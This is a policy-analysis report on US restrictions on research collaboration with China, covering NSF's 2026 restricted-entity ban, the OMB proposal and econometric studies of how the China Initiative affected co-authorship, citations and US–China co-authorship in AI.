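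The charge that a joint paper gave away its results is weak, because publication makes those results public. Chinese co-authors may also pick up unwritten know-how, but American co-authors do too. The Association of American Universities and another university association argued that joint projects reveal what China is doing in fields where it is already ahead.

How much the Chinese military gains therefore depends on the field and on what each side already knows. Kivelson's argument is weaker in AI, where research can be put to use quickly. But Chinese laboratories now publish much of the leading AI research themselves, so they have less to learn from an American co-author than they did in 2010. The military's gain cannot be measured by counting papers. Reviewing each project could take differences between fields and collaborators into account, but it is slow and relies on officials who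 may know little about the field.

### The SAFE Research Act and its successor

Moolenaar cited his committee's investigations in support of the SAFE Research Act, which the House attached to its defence bill in 2025. Zhang (2025) explains in *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with ‘Hostile’ Foreign Ties* that the act would have barred federal grants to anyone affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity". Researchers would have stayed ineligible for five years after cutting the tie, unless they did so within 90 days of the law's passage. Agency heads could have waived the ban case by case.

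Applicants would also have had to disclose five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bill would have punished researchers for past ties even if those ties were legal and fully disclosed. Its broad definition of affiliation could include a teaching relationship. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected that this contradicted exemptions in the CHIPS and Science Act.

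The two university associations said that universities would in practice have to stop working with many foreign institutions to keep their federal funding. They also complained that Congress had never properly debated the bill and that agencies were losing the staff who would enforce it. The Senate's defence bill did not include the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. The negotiators also dropped two narrower House and Senate proposals on universities and researchers with defence funding.

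In May 2026, lawmakers introduced a narrower bill in the House (H.R. 8901) and the Senate (S. 4525). Six weeks later, NSF announced its own ban, which did not require a new law.

### The NSF letter of 8 July 2026

NSF provides about a quarter of federal funding for basic research at American universities, according to Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), and it is a major funder of academic AI research. Its letter, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, announced that it would stop funding joint research with organisations on a range of US government lists. Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026) notes that NSF had previously approved such work case by case. NSF now argued that no safeguards could reduce the risk enough.

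The ban would affect grants and researchers differently:

- **NSF money** could not go to a project meant to involve research with a restricted entity or its employees.
- **Senior researchers on a grant** could not work with a restricted entity or its employees on the research NSF was funding. For as long as the grant lasted, they also could not hold a post at a restricted entity or accept research funding from one, even for unrelated work.

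Senior researchers and an authorised university official would both have to certify compliance when they submitted a proposal. *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, warns that a false certification could expose a university to claims under the False Claims Act, a civil law against cheating the government. Recklessness is enough for liability, so a university that hardly checked could be liable even if it had not meant to deceive anyone.

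The restricted entities come from lists kept by the Commerce, Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Defense Departments, among other agencies. They include hundreds of Chinese organisations, from the telecommunications company Huawei to leading universities. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, objects that the US government created several of the lists for other purposes. One limits who can supply the American military, and another keeps certain telecommunications equipment off the US market. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but its point is fair, because writing a mathematics paper with a company is not necessarily dangerous just because the company is an unsafe supplier of phone networks.

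The strongest practical objections came from the University of California (2026), which received 994 NSF awards in fiscal year 2025. It pointed out that NSF had not defined "collaboration", that agencies could change their lists partway through a five-year grant, and that the lists name organisations but not their staff. A university therefore cannot reliably find out whether a co-author in Shanghai has a second job at a listed laboratory. The University of California asked NSF to let universities rely on official information and on what researchers tell them in good faith.

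### A softer draft, and a stricter proposal from the White House

NSF planned to introduce the ban along with a new version of its grant rules. It published a first draft in June 2026 and received more than 3,200 comments. In late October it released a revised draft that kept the ban but narrowed it. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB, 2026) welcomed several of the changes. NSF had tied the ban to named government lists, adopted definitions from existing law, and kept a protection for conferences and exchanges where scientists share information openly.

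Other groups were less satisfied. On 4 December, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) called the proposal "watered-down" but reported warnings that it could still complicate universities' compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. The proposed ban was not yet in force then. NSF had said it aimed to issue the new rules in the early to middle part of fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Until then, its existing disclosure rules and its ban on members of malign talent programmes apply.

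The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has proposed a much broader ban. Its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), published on 29 May, would rewrite the grant rules for every federal agency, with the stated aim of improving oversight of public money. One section would forbid using federal funds for collaborations with a "covered foreign country" or "covered foreign entity", according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026). The ban would cover all of China, whether or not a particular university was on a list.

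*Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' summary of a Washington Post report, describes this part of OMB's proposal as extending the Wolf Amendment to all agencies. But it would go further, because it also covers multilateral projects, which the Wolf Amendment allows. The Post analysed 50,000 of the public comments on the proposal and found that about 88% were negative, though many of the critics may have been more concerned about other parts, such as the greater power it would give political appointees over grants.

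OMB meant its rule to take effect in October. Congress has barred it from taking further action until 11 December, as Knott (2026) reports in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*, and NSF removed the parts of its own draft that relied on OMB's proposal. The relief for researchers may be temporary. The University of California noted that, under NSF's first draft, OMB's government-wide rules would apply to NSF grants even where NSF's guidance did not mention them. FASEB found a similar problem in the revised draft's section on ending grants. If OMB finalises its ban on Chinese collaborations, NSF may have to enforce it regardless of its own rules.

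### Writing a paper with a colleague in Beijing

Suppose an American professor has an NSF grant to study how neural networks learn and wants to write a paper on the results with a colleague at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, which is on the Commerce Department's Entity List.

Under the NSF rules in force on 4 December 2026, she can write the paper. She must report any support she receives for her research, such as free computing time from the Chinese university, and she must not belong to a malign talent programme. The Entity List restricts exports, so she might need a licence to send her colleague equipment or unpublished software, but not to share results that they intend to publish.

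Under NSF's planned ban, a researcher probably could not write a paper reporting NSF-funded research done with an employee of a restricted entity. This depends on what NSF counts as "collaboration". The University of Kentucky told its researchers in *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026) that NSF seemed to be interpreting the word broadly and had indicated that co-authorship might be affected. Kevin Wozniak of COGR said that co-authors have not always collaborated, but that the National Institutes of Health treats co-authorship as one sign of collaboration. The researcher and the employee could probably still discuss their work at an open conference.

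She could write a different paper with him if NSF did not fund the research. She would have to keep the grant out of it completely, which would be difficult if both projects shared a doctoral student and computers. She also could not accept research money from his university while her NSF grant lasted.

The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), summarising an article in Science, reports that Tsinghua is not on the lists NSF plans to use (*美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作*, 2026). If the colleague worked at Tsinghua, the professor could write the paper under NSF's ban, unless the colleague also worked for a listed organisation. OMB's proposal would forbid her to use federal money for a paper with either university.

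| Rules | Co-author at the listed university | Co-author at Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|
| NSF rules in force on 4 December 2026 | Allowed; she must report any support | Allowed; she must report any support |
| NSF's planned ban | Probably barred if NSF funds the research | Allowed, unless he also works for a listed organisation |
| OMB's proposal | Barred if any federal money supports the work | Barred if any federal money supports the work |

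These proposals could affect the professor's choice of co-author before any of them becomes final. Steptoe advised universities to start reviewing joint publications, visiting scholars and data-sharing in advance. The University of Kentucky asked researchers with foreign partners on NSF projects to have those partners checked against the lists.

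## Did the measures reduce joint research and scientific output?

American and Chinese researchers write fewer papers together than they did before the China Initiative. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) reports that joint papers fell by nearly 20% between 2017 and 2024. Simon and Wagner want more cooperation with China and wrote for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy. But the National Science Foundation figures they cite show a similar drop, from about 55,000 joint papers in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022.

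The decline in American research collaboration was particular to China. Over the same seven years, the number of papers Americans wrote with researchers in the European Union grew by 21%, and the number they wrote with Indian researchers nearly doubled.

American policy is an obvious possible cause of the decline in joint research, but Chinese researchers also had less need of foreign partners. According to Simon and Wagner, the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell from more than 35% in 2000 to less than 18% in 2023. The trend also varied by field. Over a decade, joint work on wireless technology fell by 54%, which could reflect American security concerns, while joint work on genetic epidemiology grew by 78%. But joint work on water treatment and urban transport each fell by about 46%, and security concerns seem an unlikely cause in those fields. Simon and Wagner suspect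 that Chinese industrial policy influenced some researchers' choices.

### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of the American measures with a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose, in invented numbers, that American scientists with Chinese co-authors published 10 papers a year each before the measures and 11 afterwards. Their output grew, so the measures look harmless. But suppose that similar scientists with German co-authors went from 8 papers to 10. If the China-linked scientists would otherwise have gained two papers as well, they should have reached 12. The measures then cost them one paper a year, or about 8% of what they would have published:

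$$\text{effect} = (11 - 10) - (10 - 8) = -1$$

The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the groups, such as the China-linked scientists' higher output. It also removes anything that changed both groups equally, such as general growth in publishing.

The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the measures. Nobody can observe this, so researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years. That check supports the assumption but cannot rule out a new shock that hit only one group at the same time as the policy. The comparison group must also have been unaffected by the policy. If the scientists with German co-authors also lost work because of it, the calculation understates the damage.

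The estimated loss also depends on whether the comparison uses absolute or percentage changes. In the example, the output of scientists with German co-authors grew by 25%. If the China-linked scientists' output would otherwise have grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 12.5 papers, and the estimated loss rises to 12%. Many studies compare percentage changes by taking logarithms.

### The NIH investigations

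One of the main studies is about a separate campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On 20 August 2018, ten weeks before Sessions announced the China Initiative, NIH director Francis Collins wrote to American universities about foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. NIH then contacted universities about individual grant holders, mostly over foreign money or positions they had not reported.

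By July 2021, the disclosed cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases had a Chinese connection, according to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024). Some scientists lost their grants or jobs, but few faced a criminal investigation. *China Initiative Still Haunted* (Cheng, 2024), a data-journalism project, found that the number of cases peaked in 2019.

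*Pandora's Box* reports that Monica Bertagnolli, who became NIH director in 2023, acknowledged that government action had created a "difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian colleagues. She promised to work with universities to repair relations.

### American life scientists with Chinese partners

Jia and colleagues asked whether the NIH campaign had made American life scientists less productive. They looked at researchers who had led at least two biomedical papers from 2010 to 2014. Of these, 35,140 had coauthored papers with someone at a Chinese institution in those years. The comparison group was 78,086 scientists who had coauthored papers with people in other foreign countries but never with anyone in China up to 2018. They tracked both groups' papers from 2015 to 2021 and treated 2019 as the first year in which the investigations could have had an effect.

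The China-linked scientists published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than the comparison group's record would predict, and the papers they published each year drew about 10% fewer citations in total. These scientists had averaged 5.9 biomedical papers a year, so each lost only about one paper every eight years. The drop in citations is much larger but harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the scientists' work got worse or other people became less willing to cite it. A third possibility is that Chinese co-authors bring Chinese readers, so a paper without them may draw fewer citations even if it is just as good.

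The two groups also differed greatly before the investigations, when the China-linked scientists' papers drew an average of 384 citations per year of publication, against 114 for the comparison group. Without adjustment for past productivity and ethnicity, the estimated loss of citations is nearly twice as large, so the 10% figure depends on how well the adjustment works. The estimate remains similar under several other methods, including one that reweights the comparison group to resemble the China-linked scientists. The two groups had also followed similar trends until 2018.

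The 214 scientists NIH investigated cannot account for an effect of this size. Even if all of them had been in the China-linked group and had stopped publishing, the group's average output would have fallen by only about 0.6%. Jia and colleagues also found similar losses at universities with and without publicly known investigations. If the estimates are right, most of the loss was among scientists NIH never investigated.

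Interviews with 12 scientists suggest why citations might fall more than papers. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had all but closed the laboratory. Some whom the investigations had not directly affected said they could still work with China, but that any reporting mistake might draw intense scrutiny. Some had relied on Chinese laboratories for equipment or on Chinese partners to recruit doctoral students. Several had changed their research topic, and scientists who lose a good project usually publish something else. Twelve volunteers are too few to show how common any of this was.

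The China-linked scientists did not make up for the loss by working more with scientists in other countries. Losses were greater in fields with more NIH funding and in fields with more US–China papers. Asian and non-Asian scientists lost about the same share of citations overall, although Asian scientists lost more on papers with NIH or Chinese funding.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to all of science and engineering. It compared 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues from 2009 to 2013 against a matched group of 13,685 who had worked only with colleagues from other countries. After 2018, the China-linked scientists received 17.5% less federal research money a year than the matched group. By the end of 2021, 92% of the China-linked scientists and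 95% of the matched group were still publishing.

Some of these scientists may have lost funding because they stopped applying, as several respondents to a 2021 survey said they had, rather than because agencies turned them down. Many moved to new topics, and those who did generally lost less funding. Changing topic did not help in the most sensitive fields, which include nanotechnology and digital hardware. Li and colleagues mention that Gang Chen, the MIT professor whose case prosecutors dropped, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

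### Chinese researchers who had relied on Americans

In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about scientists in China. They compared 23,662 researchers who had depended heavily on American co-authors from 2008 to 2012 and had no European ones with 17,858 who had depended on Europeans and had no American ones. Both groups lived in China and had similar publication records, so China's rapid scientific growth should have helped them about equally.

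After 2018, the researchers with American ties wrote fewer papers with Americans. Their chance of publishing with a new or recent American co-author fell by about 7%, while their chance of publishing with a long-standing one rose. They found other partners and published only about 1% fewer papers in total. But the new partners had weaker citation records, and the researchers published about 12% fewer papers in the top 5% of journals.

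The paper reports a 13% loss of citations in its abstract, but a loss of about four citations a year, or 6% of the earlier average, in its results section. The lower figure agrees with the paper's other numbers. A loss of 13% matches only the most-cited third of the researchers, who lost about 16 citations a year from an average of 118. The middle third lost about 6%. It makes sense that the most-cited researchers lost most, because they had the best American partners and would have had the most trouble replacing them. Losses were also larger in fields that Americans dominated.

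American partners seem to have contributed more to joint papers than their share of the author list suggests. Aghion and colleagues credited Americans with a fraction of each joint paper, so that one American among four authors counted as a quarter. By that measure, losing American partners should have reduced each researcher's output by 0.004 top-journal papers a year, but the actual drop was four times as large. Without the American partner, many of these papers would probably not have been written or would have appeared in less prestigious journals.

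The two groups had similar publication records, but they are less comparable than this suggests. Without adjustments for field, seniority and past performance, their trends often differed even before 2018. The sample also excluded everyone who had worked with both Americans and Europeans, and those researchers had stronger records on average.

Another possible problem is that the measures also affected Chinese work with Europeans. *The Displacement Effects of US-China Political Tensions* (Geng, Wu and Chen, 2025) examines collaboration among 29 leading countries in innovation from 2016 to 2022. It finds that the China Initiative significantly reduced US–China collaboration and also affected China's collaboration with some other advanced economies. If those economies include the main European ones, Aghion and colleagues have underestimated the American effect, because the measures also hurt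 their comparison group. Their data suggest that this problem was limited, since the European share of co-authors on Chinese papers kept rising.

Geng and colleagues also found rapid growth in collaboration within China and between China and non-Western countries. US–China collaboration suffered in medicine and health as well as in engineering, which is further evidence that researchers pulled back from subjects with no clear link to national security. But country-level data are much cruder than data on individual scientists, and most of the period after the announcement fell during the pandemic.

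### Students, citations and Chinese names

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) studies the broader political climate. It dates the start of the tensions to 2016, the year of Trump's first election campaign, and its data end in 2019. Because it focuses mainly on hostility towards Chinese people, it often compares people with Chinese names to people without them, regardless of citizenship.

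The data on students come from 129,223 online CVs of people who began a doctorate between 2008 and 2019. From 2016, students with Chinese names became 15% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, relative to other students. They went to other English-speaking countries instead and were no more likely to stay in China, so better Chinese universities do not seem to explain the change. Those who studied in the United States became 4% less likely to take their first job there.

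The fall also appeared, to a smaller degree, among students with Chinese names whose previous degree was from outside China. Visa rules aimed at Chinese citizens would not have stopped most of them. Flynn and colleagues see this as evidence of a chilling effect, in which people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences. However, the CVs come from ORCID, a website that researchers choose to join, and its members publish more than other researchers, so the results may not hold for ordinary doctoral students.

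Flynn and colleagues also compared references to American and British papers in the same Chinese articles, and found that Chinese scientists began to cite American papers less. The American share fell by about 6.5% relative to the British share, and by about 10% for papers less than five years old. American scientists cited Chinese work as much as before.

The paper compares the productivity of scientists with Chinese names in the United States to that of similar colleagues without them. Its latest version estimates that these scientists' productivity fell by 8–11% and that they became 10% more likely to stop publishing, up from 2–6% and 7% in the October 2024 version. Estimates that change this much depend heavily on how the comparison is set up. In China, scientists who had built mainly on American work published as much as those who had built on British work.

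The starting date is the weakest point. Most students who began a doctorate in autumn 2016 had chosen their university by that spring, when Trump was still a candidate, and most articles published in 2016 were finished before the election. An abrupt change in 2016 is therefore very early for a response to American policy, and the worst tensions came later. The comparison with Britain is also a problem because Britain voted to leave the European Union that year.

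### Where the results agree, and which country lost more

| Study | People studied | Comparison group | Outcome years | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with Chinese co-authors | US life scientists with other foreign co-authors | 2015–2021 | Papers −2%, citations −10% |
| Li and colleagues | US scientists in all technical fields with Chinese co-authors | Similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | 2014–2023 | Federal funding −17.5%; more stopped publishing |
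| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with US co-authors | Researchers in China with European co-authors | 2013–2021 | Papers −1%, citations −6%, top-journal papers −12% |
| Geng and colleagues | US–China collaboration | Collaboration among 29 countries | 2016–2022 | US–China collaboration down; Chinese domestic and non-Western collaboration up |
| Flynn and colleagues | Students and scientists with Chinese names | Students and scientists without Chinese names | 2008–2019 | US doctoral enrolment −15%; US-based scientists' output −8 to −11% |

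Scientists in the United States and China who had collaborated with colleagues in the other country kept publishing at nearly the same rate, but their papers had less influence. Two teams found this using different databases and comparison groups, which makes it the most convincing result in the literature.

Flynn and colleagues found no loss of productivity in China, but they counted papers, and by that measure Aghion and colleagues found almost no loss either. The two teams also defined exposure differently, Flynn's by citations of American papers and Aghion's by work with American co-authors. This matters because a Chinese scientist can keep reading American papers whatever the Justice Department does, but may lose an American co-author.

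The disagreement about timing is more serious. Jia and colleagues found no divergence between their groups before 2019, while Flynn and colleagues found changes from 2016. Students may have reacted sooner than established scientists, who had projects to finish. But the citation results are harder to explain as a response to measures that began in 2018, which suggests that some of the drift had other causes.

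China probably lost more research. Aghion and colleagues found losses per researcher similar to those Jia and colleagues found, but China depended more on the partnership. About half of China's papers in the top 5% of journals had an author with a current or past American affiliation, while about a third of America's had an author with a current or past Chinese one. Jia and colleagues compared each country's growth across fields. For every ten percentage points of additional citation loss they estimated in a field, output grew about 5% less in China and about 3% less in the United States, relative to 48 other countries. This is a correlation, and the fields with the most joint work may have slowed for other reasons.

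Even so, the losses were small compared with China's growth. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the researchers they studied, those most dependent on Americans, lost about 92,000 citations a year. That was 1.4% of all citations to Chinese papers in 2017, or about a third of one year's normal growth. The total loss must be higher, since the estimate leaves out other researchers, but China still overtook the United States in scientific output.

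The United States mainly lost people. Flynn and colleagues estimate that about 5,760 Chinese students who would have started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not. When students go to Canada or Australia instead, American output does not fall for several years, so studies that end in 2021 would miss most of the loss. If the aim was to slow Chinese science relative to American science, the measures may have worked a little in the short run, but they would reduce American output later.

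### What scientists said about their own choices

Lee and Li, in *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*, asked scientists directly about the fear that researchers inferred from behavior in the publication studies. They surveyed researchers and graduate students at 83 leading American universities between May and July 2021, while the China Initiative was still running. They invited everyone with a Chinese surname, about 14,000 people, and an equal number chosen at random from everyone else.

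About half of the respondents of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others. Among those who had worked with China in the previous three years, 41% of the scientists of Chinese descent had limited communication with their Chinese collaborators, compared with 13% of the others. In this same group, 24% of the scientists of Chinese descent and 6% of the others had decided to leave China out of future projects.

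Only 98 of the scientists had ended or suspended a collaboration early, and 60 of them gave the China Initiative as a reason. This is the most direct evidence that the initiative itself changed scientists' behaviour, but it comes from very few people. Nearly 40% of the 98 also mentioned travel bans or visa problems.

Some of the chilling effect may have come from cautious university administrators. Scientists who thought their university had discouraged work with China were more likely to have limited contact with Chinese partners. This correlation (0.36, where 1 would be perfect) was stronger than the one between limiting contact and feeling racially profiled by the government (0.25). However, frightened scientists may also have read routine university emails as warnings.

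Only 6.8% of those invited responded, so the percentages may be far from the true figures for American science. People who were angry about the initiative had more reason to respond, but the most frightened may not have responded at all. Some of those invited wrote to Lee to check that the survey was real, and colleagues told her they would have suspected an FBI trap if they had not known her. Lee and Li conclude that the problem was probably worse than their figures show. That is possible, but the low response rate could also have made the figures too high.

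The Committee of 100, the Chinese American association that also published Kim's work on prosecutions, sponsored the survey, and the report called for an end to the initiative. The sample covers only leading universities. The gap between the two groups is more reliable than either percentage because both groups answered the same questions at the same universities. The gap is also so large that only extreme differences in who responded could explain all of it.

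### Could the pandemic explain the losses?

Covid-19 closed laboratories and stopped travel from early 2020, little more than a year after the measures began. Comparison groups can account for the disruption that all countries shared, but not for disruption specific to China, which kept its borders largely closed until January 2023, long after most Western countries had reopened. For reasons unrelated to the measures, an American researcher with a partner in Shanghai lost far more contact than one with a partner in Munich.

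The main reply to the argument that the pandemic caused the losses is that they began before it. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2022), a working paper by Jia and colleagues, reports a significant fall in 2019 alone. This evidence is good but not decisive, because the fall is in citations to papers published in 2019, and those papers collected most of their citations in 2020 and later, when the pandemic had changed what scientists were reading and writing. However, leaving out papers about Covid did not change the result.

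Jia and colleagues also point out that losses were greater in fields with more joint US–China work, but border closures would have hurt those same fields most. The link they find with NIH funding is better evidence of the measures' effect, because China's border rules had no connection with who funded an American laboratory. That link is weaker, however. Each standard deviation of extra NIH funding in a field was associated with an additional loss of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.0 points for joint work.

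The pandemic probably hid the effect of American policy in some fields. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and many joint papers with Americans followed. Aghion and colleagues found very little loss in medicine, perhaps because governments and universities were more willing to support joint work on health.

The later figures are the best reason to doubt that the pandemic was the main cause. By 2024 China had been open for more than a year, yet its joint papers with the United States were still nearly 20% below their 2017 level, while joint US–EU papers were well above their 2017 level. Some of the 2024 papers would have come from projects begun while the border was closed, so the pandemic may have had a delayed effect. But if the interruption had been temporary, US–Chinese papers should have at least begun to recover. The pandemic probably made the losses of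 2020 to 2022 larger, and some other cause kept the partnership from recovering.

### Which measure did the damage?

None of these studies can separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of the other measures. The State Department shortened some visas in June 2018, NIH sent its letter in August, and Sessions announced the initiative in November, during a trade war. Proclamation 10043 followed in May 2020. Jia and colleagues attribute their results to the NIH investigations, and Aghion and colleagues attribute theirs to the China Initiative, but both teams compare the years up to 2018 with later years. Aghion and colleagues say they use "China Initiative" to mean all the restrictions on joint research that the Trump administration imposed in 2018.

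China's policies changed in the same years. In March 2020, the government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals, as Flynn and colleagues note. Some Chinese research groups also began to avoid American partners by choice, according to Simon and Wagner. Aghion and colleagues' comparison with Europe controls for a general turn inward, which would have affected work with Europeans too, but not for a Chinese decision to avoid Americans in particular.

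To isolate the initiative's effect, researchers would need to find scientists who were exposed to it but not to the other measures. Funding source doesn't separate them cleanly. NIH had little power over physicists funded by the Energy Department, but fear spreads beyond one agency's grant holders, and scientists in any field could read about Gang Chen's arrest. Jia and colleagues found losses on papers without NIH funding as well as on papers with it. If everyone with Chinese ties was frightened, researchers have no unexposed group to use as a comparison.

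The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022, but joint research had not recovered by 2024. Ending the initiative was therefore not enough to restore the partnership. Prosecutions may still have been the main cause of the decline, because other factors could have prevented a recovery. The visa ban and the funding rules remained, the House committee had begun to investigate joint papers, and scientists who had lost a Chinese partner may not have wanted to start again.

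The estimates are therefore best read as the combined effect of American measures, the hostility around them and, to some extent, Chinese policy and the pandemic. There is strong evidence that these factors together reduced joint research. The evidence that prosecutions did more harm than NIH letters or visa refusals is weak because it comes mostly from the 60 survey respondents who named the initiative.

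Most of this evidence is not about AI. Jia and colleagues studied medicine and biology, Aghion and colleagues included computer science as one of 16 fields, and Flynn and colleagues combined all the sciences. The closest evidence is from Li and colleagues, who found that departures were concentrated in a few areas, including engineering and computing, a category far broader than AI. The investigations may have affected AI researchers less than biologists, because AI researchers depend less on NIH and many need only computers and data to work with someone abroad. But the US government repeatedly named AI as a sensitive field, and Simon and Wagner list it among the fields where joint work fell most sharply.

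## How has US–China co-authorship in AI changed?

American and Chinese researchers wrote slightly more AI papers together in 2021 than in 2020, although their joint output across all of science was already falling. By other measures, the two AI communities had been moving apart for years. These measures can diverge because China's rapid growth raises some and lowers others.

### Counts, shares and closeness

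The simplest measure of US–China co-authorship is the number of joint papers, but this number tends to rise whenever the field grows. Dividing it by a country's total output gives the share of that country's papers with a co-author in the other country. The two shares can move in opposite directions because one country's output may grow faster than the other's.

A third measure takes account of both countries' output at once. Okamura (2022), in *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'*, calls it "affinity", though *closeness* is a plainer word. It divides the joint papers by all papers that have an author in either country:

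$$A = \frac{n_{XY}}{n_X + n_Y - n_{XY}}$$

Here $n_X$ and $n_Y$ are the numbers of papers from each country, and $n_{XY}$ is the number they wrote together. The subtraction avoids counting joint papers twice. Closeness is 0 if the countries never collaborate and 1 if they write every paper together. The study described earlier, of AI journal articles from 1991 to 2020, found shares that imply a closeness of about 0.07.

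An invented example shows how the count can rise while closeness falls:

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| American papers | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Chinese papers | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Joint papers | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Joint papers as a share of American papers | 20% | 25% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 20% | 10% |
| Closeness | 0.111 | 0.077 |

In this example, joint papers grew by half, and a larger share of American papers had a Chinese co-author. But Chinese output tripled, and most of the additional papers had no American author, so closeness fell by almost a third without anyone having to end a collaboration. Okamura found a milder real case between the United States and Japan, whose joint papers increased over a decade while their closeness did not noticeably increase.

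Closeness also has a ceiling when one country publishes much more than the other. In the example's later year, it could not exceed 0.4 even if every American paper had a Chinese co-author. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank, reduces this problem by dividing joint papers by the geometric average of the two countries' output, $\sqrt{n_X n_Y}$. It also gives less weight to papers that have authors from other countries. Leaving out that weighting, ASPI's measure falls by about a fifth between the example's two years, from 0.20 to 0.16.

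### The number of joint papers

The most quoted counts come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). In the 2022 edition, Stanford HAI counted 9,660 US–China papers in 2021, five times as many as in 2010. The South China Morning Post reported this as a fall, because the count for 2020 was above 10,000. But the 2023 edition showed a rise of 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. Databases take time to add new papers, which may be why the 2021 count looked lower in the earlier edition.

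The 2023 edition reported that US–China co-authorship had grown about fourfold since 2010, or roughly 13% a year on average. The 2.1% increase was a sharp slowdown and the smallest annual rise of the period. American and Chinese researchers still wrote 2.5 times as many AI papers together as British and Chinese researchers, the next most productive pair.

In a separate count, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, also found growth of about 3% in 2021. The Observatory contrasted this with a Japanese government analysis of all scientific fields, in which US–China papers fell by 5% that year while international papers overall rose by 7%. The two analyses used different databases, so the gap of eight percentage points between their US–China figures is approximate. But both AI counts rose while the all-science count fell, which is good evidence that AI had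 not yet followed the general decline.

The slowdown in joint AI papers may partly reflect slower growth in the field. The AI Index's *Research and Development* (2024) reported that the number of AI publications worldwide rose from about 88,000 in 2010 to more than 240,000 in 2022, but grew by only 1.1% in 2022.

Most later figures rank countries. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) cited the Observatory's count of more than 46,000 joint AI papers over a decade, the most of any two countries. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) described an analysis by the research technology company Digital Science, with data up to 2024, which found that China was the strongest AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union. China could keep that position even while joint work declined. ASPI found that the United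 States was still China's largest partner in critical technologies years after their collaboration began to shrink.

### Why the two countries' shares diverged

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) examined 496,577 papers from leading AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021. American papers became increasingly likely to have a Chinese co-author, but Chinese papers became slightly less likely to have an American one after 2017.

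As in the invented example, joint papers were growing faster than American output but more slowly than Chinese output. If American pressure had been the main influence on AI collaboration by 2021, the share of American papers written jointly should have fallen too. However, Zhou and colleagues' data end in 2021, and many papers published that year came from projects begun earlier.

The growth in China's output can account for much of the fall in the share of its AI papers that have American co-authors. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) found that China produced 4.9% of the world's AI publications in 2000 and about 36% in 2025, while the American share fell from 27.6% to 12.0%. Because China published about three times as much as the United States in 2025, only about a third of Chinese papers could have had American co-authors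 even if every American paper had a Chinese co-author.

### The turn in 2019 and the longer drift

Okamura used OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, to calculate the closeness between the United States and China in 15 fields, including AI. The two countries had grown closer in every field over the previous two decades, but around 2019 they began to move apart in most of them. In *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, Kitajima and Okamura (2023) found a similar shift when they looked at 19 broader disciplines, including computer science, with the most pronounced change in the natural sciences.

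They also compared every pair among the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and Japan. Only the United States and China moved apart, so the pandemic alone probably doesn't explain the change. ASPI found that US–Chinese collaboration in 74 critical technologies, a more sensitive group of subjects, peaked in the same year. By 2024 its size-adjusted measure of collaboration was falling back towards its 2005 level. American scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in these technologies in 2016, but in just over a quarter by the time of ASPI's study.

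ASPI sees the decline as a sign that the policies of the late 2010s were working. The timing fits, but changes in China's total output also affected closeness. Okamura found that China's recorded output in many fields peaked around 2011, fell sharply and then rose steeply from about 2016. In AI, the *Trajectories* study found that China's share of world publications fell from 29% in 2010 to 17% in 2015 before recovering. Kitajima and Okamura found that the two countries grew closer especially quickly in the early 2010s, when Chinese output was shrinking and each joint paper therefore raised closeness more. The later surge in Chinese papers would have lowered closeness again regardless of US policy.

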